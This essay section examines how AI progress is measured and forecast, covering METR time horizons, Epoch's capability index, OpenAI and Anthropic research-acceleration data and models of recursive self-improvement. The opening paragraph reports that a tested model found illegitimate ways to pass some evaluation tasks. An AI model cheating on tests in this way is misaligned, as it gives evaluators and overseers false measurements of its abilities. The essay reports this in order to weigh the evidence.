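Cheating can also make these measurements unreliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model found illegitimate ways to pass some tasks. Metavert reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

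A small number of tasks also makes it easier to raise a score without much improvement in general ability. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the 2025 results depended on tasks of one to four hours, and the data contained only 14 of these. Their topics were public, so a company could unintentionally raise its models' horizons by training them on similar material. A commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy but argued that this barely weakened the conclusion that horizons were growing exponentially.

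METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that requires judgement.

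It is harder to tell whether the growth will turn out to be an S-curve. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve that led Stine to predict infinite speed. METR does not try to fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and without slowing, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the limit. That is a good reason to leave a limit out of the calculation, but it is not evidence that there is no limit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is more sceptical, arguing that the measurements are compatible with several growth curves.

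### Three scales for the same progress

Most tests of AI report a percentage of correct answers, which cannot exceed 100. Once systems approach that ceiling, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers replace it with a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the old and new tests are not comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend through them. A system with a high score may also have little practical use. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks.

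Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way around this problem. It combines results from many tests, using a statistical model that estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each system is. On any one test, each extra point on the index multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a system that scores 150 isn't 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

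The frontier score on this index rises roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, found a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Linear growth on the index and exponential growth in time horizons can describe the same progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

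The next table shows an imaginary system that gains 15 points a year. Every five points double both its horizon and its odds of answering a question correctly on a fixed test. In the second year, it answers half of the test's questions correctly.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Score on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 minutes | 1.5% |
| 1 | 115 | 32 minutes | 11% |
| 2 | 130 | 4.3 hours | 50% |
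| 3 | 145 | 34 hours | 89% |
| 4 | 160 | 273 hours | 98.5% |

The same machine's progress would look steady if measured by the index alone and exponential if measured by the horizon. Measured by the test, it would appear to speed up for two years and then stall.

Time horizons have an advantage over the other scales because an hour of work has a fixed meaning and a price. But twice the horizon doesn't necessarily mean twice the ability, or even the same improvement at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both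 are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when the best systems were passing through that range. It can't explain the growth in 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour. In the nine months between its release and Claude Opus 4.5's, the horizon rose 5.3-fold, doubling every 113 days on average. The later correction would lengthen that doubling time somewhat.

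People who ignore the choice of scale can repeat Ashby's mistake with the IQ of a million. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a seven-month doubling time for task length and concludes that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year. At that rate, it calculates, AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. But the thousandfold growth would be in the length of software tasks. A two-hour horizon would become 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would be an enormous change, but calling it a thousandfold increase in capability assumes a unit of capability that nobody has defined. The paper does add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

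### Growth in what goes into AI

O'Neill and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. If the horizon doubled about every seven months while computation doubled every five and a half, each doubling of the horizon came with about a 2.4-fold increase in training computation.

The figure of 2.4 is only a rough guide, because the two records cover different years and better algorithms and data also contributed. It still shows why the trend could slow. If the relationship held exactly and computation began to double only every 11 months, the horizon would double every 14 months. Over three years it would grow about sixfold, compared with 35-fold under the old trend.

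Moving resources from one use to another can also speed up progress temporarily. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Its writer expected the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold only twice, to 100%. After that, the computation for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computation.

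The evidence from 2026 is disputed. METR investigated Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and found that Anthropic's scores on an internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and that it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

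These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without making its training runs grow faster. Outsiders can't work out how much each input contributed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors.

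### From test tasks to real research

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people or AI systems, and rarely include a penalty for mistakes. METR lists these differences, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they make the graph almost useless for judging whether AI will replace human workers. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. In other research, METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

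OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents between March and October 2026. The first two rows of the table give the company's estimates of how often the agents succeeded without help. The last two give the time horizons that these success rates imply, roughly calculated with the same logistic curve that METR uses.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
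| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, which is a doubling time of about five months and close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success rates rose more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. An agent in October was far more likely to finish a long task than one in March, but a researcher who needed it to succeed four times out of five could still give it only about 15 minutes of work.

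The calculation is uncertain because it extrapolates from two points to tasks much shorter than either, but Naam gets a similar result with a different method. He estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

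Naam calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks put the 80% horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times higher than Google's. Part of the gap comes from how each side measures human time, because an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. A full tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which messy tasks could easily account for.

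Researchers at OpenAI, at least, have adopted AI quickly. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, 62% more than in September. The effect on the whole economy may take longer. O'Neill and colleagues describe economic forecasts in which AI adds only a few percent to world output over a decade, partly because firms are slow to adopt it. But those forecasts considered only the models of the time, such as GPT-4.

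### What the results mean for the category-mismatch objection

AI progress has so far been broad, whereas some versions of the objection, such as Dreyfus's monkey in the tree, predict that AI will improve at a narrow set of tasks and then stop. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found exponential trends there too, though at very different levels. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% in a framework cited by O'Neill and colleagues that covers ten areas of cognition. GPT-5 is one of a group of models that do well at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but badly at storing long-term memories.

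METR expects AI's horizons to differ by several factors of ten across all economically valuable tasks. Even a large gap would put an occupation only a few years behind programming if AI improved at the same rate in both. If AI's horizon in an occupation is a thousandth of its horizon in programming, it needs ten doublings to reach programming's current level. That would take about five and a half years at 196 days per doubling, or two and a half at 89.

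AI's performance also varies more than a person's across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on one two-hour task was therefore much weaker evidence that it would succeed at another than a person's success would be. Brooks's warning against judging AI by a single performance still applies, although the systems he had in mind could do far less.

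OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring a training run may be easier to specify than writing software that has to work with many other systems.

Models have so far done worst at tasks that require judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for, because success is difficult to define and may take years to confirm.

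These results suggest dividing tasks by how easily their results can be checked, rather than by whether they are physical or mental. AI has improved fastest at mental tasks whose results are easy to check. In this respect, proving a theorem is more like driving on a smooth road than running a company. The part of the objection about steering is the best supported, since people still do most of the choosing. But two tests of judgement from a single month can't show whether AI's judgement is improving slowly or started from a lower level.

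### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters who had these measurements have erred in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* is by a forecaster who predicted early in 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by May it had estimated Mythos Preview's at 16 or more.

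The forecast may still have been reasonable. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models of late 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is above the forecast's median of 24 hours but within its range. Todd's figure is an extrapolation, and nobody has measured it directly.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, overestimated the pace of AI progress. It predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly ten times Todd's estimate. Because a tenfold error in task length is only 3.3 doublings, the forecast would be about ten months early at the 2024–2026 rate and a little over a year early at the rate since 2023. Naam's objection is more serious, because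 if the 80% horizon on real tasks is barely growing, the delay could be much longer.

Forecasts of general AI are harder to check because the dates they predict have not arrived yet. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026, the median was 2032. This shift shows that AI improved faster than forecasters had expected, but it doesn't show that 2032 is right. In a large 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

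Some specialists have since become much more alarmed. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing in late 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all. Cotra, whose 2020 report gave 2052 as its central estimate for transformative AI, now works at METR. She said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for much better evidence. Both statements depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which a time horizon does not measure.

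### Whether the wheel and the airliner still help

Vehicles add nothing useful to METR's data on the rate of AI progress. Airliner speeds took 12 years to double even in their best period, while METR's time horizon has doubled every 89 to 196 days. Averaging the two would make the forecast worse. Airliners also add no evidence that machines can write software well, because people can watch them do it.

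The history of transport is least informative about the abilities that the measurements leave in doubt, those at which AI is still weak, such as choosing what to work on. Drivers and pilots decided where vehicles went, so that history contains few examples of machines taking over this kind of work.

The AI data can't show how a trend ends. The airliner is one example, but computing offers a closer one. Chip clock speeds doubled more than eight times between 1981 and 2000, then levelled off within a few years. The time horizon also doubled about eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

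## Whether tools for thinking speed up their own improvement

AI systems can write code, run experiments and propose ideas for the AI systems that will replace them. This effect, called research feedback, has no close counterpart in transport. Airliners help engineers travel to meetings, but they do not design the next airliner. The history of vehicles could therefore understate how fast AI will improve.

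Good argued that machines could design better machines, which would then help with the research to improve them further, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this may not follow. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, a better machine may still take longer than its predecessor to produce the next improvement. Progress speeds up only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

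### Tools have always helped to make tools

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks that machines improving machines would be less of a change than it sounds. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that people have always used the latest tools to make the next ones, and that human ingenuity is only one part of a large system. Engineers already rely on programs for calculations that no person could do. He quotes Ramez Naam's 2010 example of Intel, which designs its chips on computers. Faster chips allow better simulations and more automatic design, which help Intel design faster chips. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger, as Google's did.

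Intel's example shows that feedback need not cause runaway growth. But Intel's size is a poor measure of the feedback, because the company's size depends on how many chips people want to buy. The chips themselves improved exponentially for decades. Design software also left much of chip design to people, so Intel's history is weak evidence about AI that could do all of it.

Vinding replies that he expects hardware production and energy to soon become bottlenecks, even if a million times as many agents worked on software. He adds that most machines already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even a machine at 15% can double its efficiency fewer than three times. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible only if the whole economy can also grow explosively.

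That conclusion is too strong for algorithms, since a better algorithm can run on existing chips. AI could therefore improve a good deal before it needed more factories or power stations. How far it could get depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

### A model with one unknown

Let A be the level of AI technology, starting at 1. Suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = 0.7 × A^p

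where dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, per year. The exponent p measures how strongly the current level affects further progress. If p is zero, there is no feedback, and A gains 0.7 every year. The table shows three other values.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 33 | Infinite after 2.9 years |
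| 10 | 20 | 1,097 | – |

When p is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Without feedback, A would grow more slowly still, reaching only 8 after ten years. When p is 1, A doubles about once a year. When p is 1.5, the first doubling takes ten months, the second seven and the third five, and A becomes infinite after about 2.9 years, much as Stine's curve of top speeds did. No real technology can become infinite, so p would have to fall before then, but A might rise a long way first.

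Feedback alone produces exponential growth only if p is exactly 1. At 0.9, A reaches about 200 after ten years, and at 1.1 it reaches about 170,000. Nothing in the model keeps p at exactly 1, so feedback alone is a poor explanation for a long exponential trend. A better one is that research effort keeps growing. If p is 0.5 and research effort grows by 20% a year, A eventually grows by 44% a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the equivalent of p is well below 1, so steady improvement requires ever more research.

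We can't infer the value of p for AI from the wheel or the airliner. Aviation could have reached the airliner's speed with many different values of p, given enough research. Yearly records of aircraft performance would help more, but they mix the effects of feedback with those of growing budgets. Even a good estimate of p for aviation might not apply to AI, because aircraft do almost none of the research that improves them.

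### What determines the strength of the feedback

In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and p has two parts. One is the direct effect of past discoveries, which can make the next discovery easier or harder. The other is the effect of AI on research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, so it finds more ways to improve them.

The second part of p is the product of the strengths of the two links. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that AI which is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.8% faster. Together the links contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.3, then p is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and progress cannot sustain its own acceleration.

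Either link can weaken when something else is in short supply. AI may be able to write experiments but lack the judgement to choose good ones, and it may have to wait for computation to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. AI that proposed ten times as many experiments would be little use to a company that could run no more than before. Good training data could also run short.

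AI may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half of the computation, and that AI can improve only the first. Making that stage ten times as efficient would cut total computation to 55% of what it was, and even eliminating the stage's computation would cut the total only to 50%. Progress would be fast for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

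Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which is why extra processors cannot speed up every program. Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, so review became the new constraint.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

AI could speed up technological progress enormously even if p stayed below 1. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think advanced AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. In that timeline, the Moon landing comes in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

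They compare the growth of human and AI cognitive labour. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, because companies keep adding computation and getting more out of it. This growth has little effect on total research effort until AI's contribution rivals the human one. Total effort should then start to grow at close to AI's rate.

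This could happen suddenly. Suppose that people do 100 units of research, growing by 4% a year, and AI does one unit, growing tenfold a year. The total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year, to 208 in the second, and to about 1,100 in the third.

More research effort may not bring a proportional increase in progress. If the speed of progress rises only with the square root of effort, a tenfold speed-up requires a hundred times the effort. With AI labour growing tenfold a year, this would delay the speed-up by only about a year. A strict bottleneck is a more serious problem, because extra thinking cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones in drug development and high-energy physics.

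The growth of AI labour also depends on people continuing to buy more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore supports a large acceleration, but not necessarily one that AI could sustain by itself.

### Walsh's objections to a runaway

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years when he wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). But he offered six arguments against the idea that AI would start to improve itself exponentially and leave human intelligence far behind.

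Two of Walsh's arguments concern assumptions about intelligence. The first is that faster hardware is not enough, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. The second is that human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, and there is no reason why passing it should set off runaway improvement. The model supports the second argument, because the threshold that matters is p = 1, and AI could cross it before or after reaching human level, or never.

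Walsh's third argument, which he considered one of the strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Speech recognition had improved greatly by 2016, but people, not the speech recognition systems, had made every improvement to deep learning, the method behind it. This was a fair description of those systems, but it is out of date for language models. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

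The fourth argument, diminishing returns, has held up better. If a machine of intelligence 1 gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it can keep improving forever without reaching 2. The fifth argument is that intelligence may have limits, and Walsh sees no reason why these must lie far above the human level. That is possible, but the physical constraints on the brain suggest that machines could be at least somewhat more intelligent than humans.

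Walsh's last argument is about problems that take rapidly more work to solve as they get larger. If adding one town to a delivery route doubled the work of finding the best route, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more towns in the same time. Walsh concedes that AI often gets by with approximate methods, but these have limits too.

He also noted that exponential growth never reaches infinity at any particular date, so it does not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. On a logarithmic scale of intelligence, he added, exponential growth is a straight line. A curve like the one for p = 1.5, however, reaches infinity at the same date on a logarithmic scale as on an ordinary one.

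### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a regular measure of AI's part in the company's research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic grades its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

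Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic graded itself using Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months. That is very fast, but the share measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up much of the work it does not lead. The share must also flatten as it nears 100%, as a test score does.

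The amount of code is an even less reliable guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this need not mean research is eight times as fast, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project still needs the same amount of code and other work. Even if coding took no time at all, they could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that they now write more code for each project, perhaps to test ideas they would once have dropped.

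Researchers can survey people about their own speed, but people judge it badly. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, and earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computation or other outside inputs. They measured capability on Epoch AI's index and calculated how much each extra point would have to add to research productivity:

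1. The efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into research have both grown about threefold a year. They infer that 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% better algorithms.
2. Records of past models suggest that algorithms 1% better raise the index by about 0.065 points.
3. To close the loop, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, which is about 15% for a whole point.

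Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic engineers later reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would have required them to work more than nine times as fast. The researchers conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though they think it is getting stronger.

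This conclusion could easily change with different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the feedback is already strong enough. But they also think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold speed-up amounts to only about 4% a point.

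The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation that found Anthropic's internal index rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

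Part of this result comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models are harder to explain that way.

The estimate matters to Anthropic because its safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI and not, for example, faster growth in computation. In early November Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, although she has not seen the unredacted report.

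Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was more cautious. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He also repeated METR's finding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

METR thinks AI's role in research probably caused most of the acceleration, whereas Naam stresses growth in spending and other inputs. METR saw far more of the company's data than he did, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight. But METR says much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

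Even if AI caused the whole doubling, p could still be below 1. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues holds outside inputs fixed, but Anthropic's outside inputs were growing. AI could also have sped up research just once, by taking over most of the coding. Research would then be limited by slower work that AI does less well, and its pace would stay at about twice the old rate.

Cotra's main extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, applies if the acceleration compounds. In a simple version, the pace of research doubles in 12 months, and research at twice the speed then needs only six months to double it again. The intervals keep halving, so the pace becomes infinite a year after the first doubling. This calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, but one observed doubling cannot show this.

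A second doubling would be stronger evidence, especially if computation and staff had not grown faster in the meantime. Outsiders would also need to know which parts of the research still slow down the rest. METR examined this question, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.
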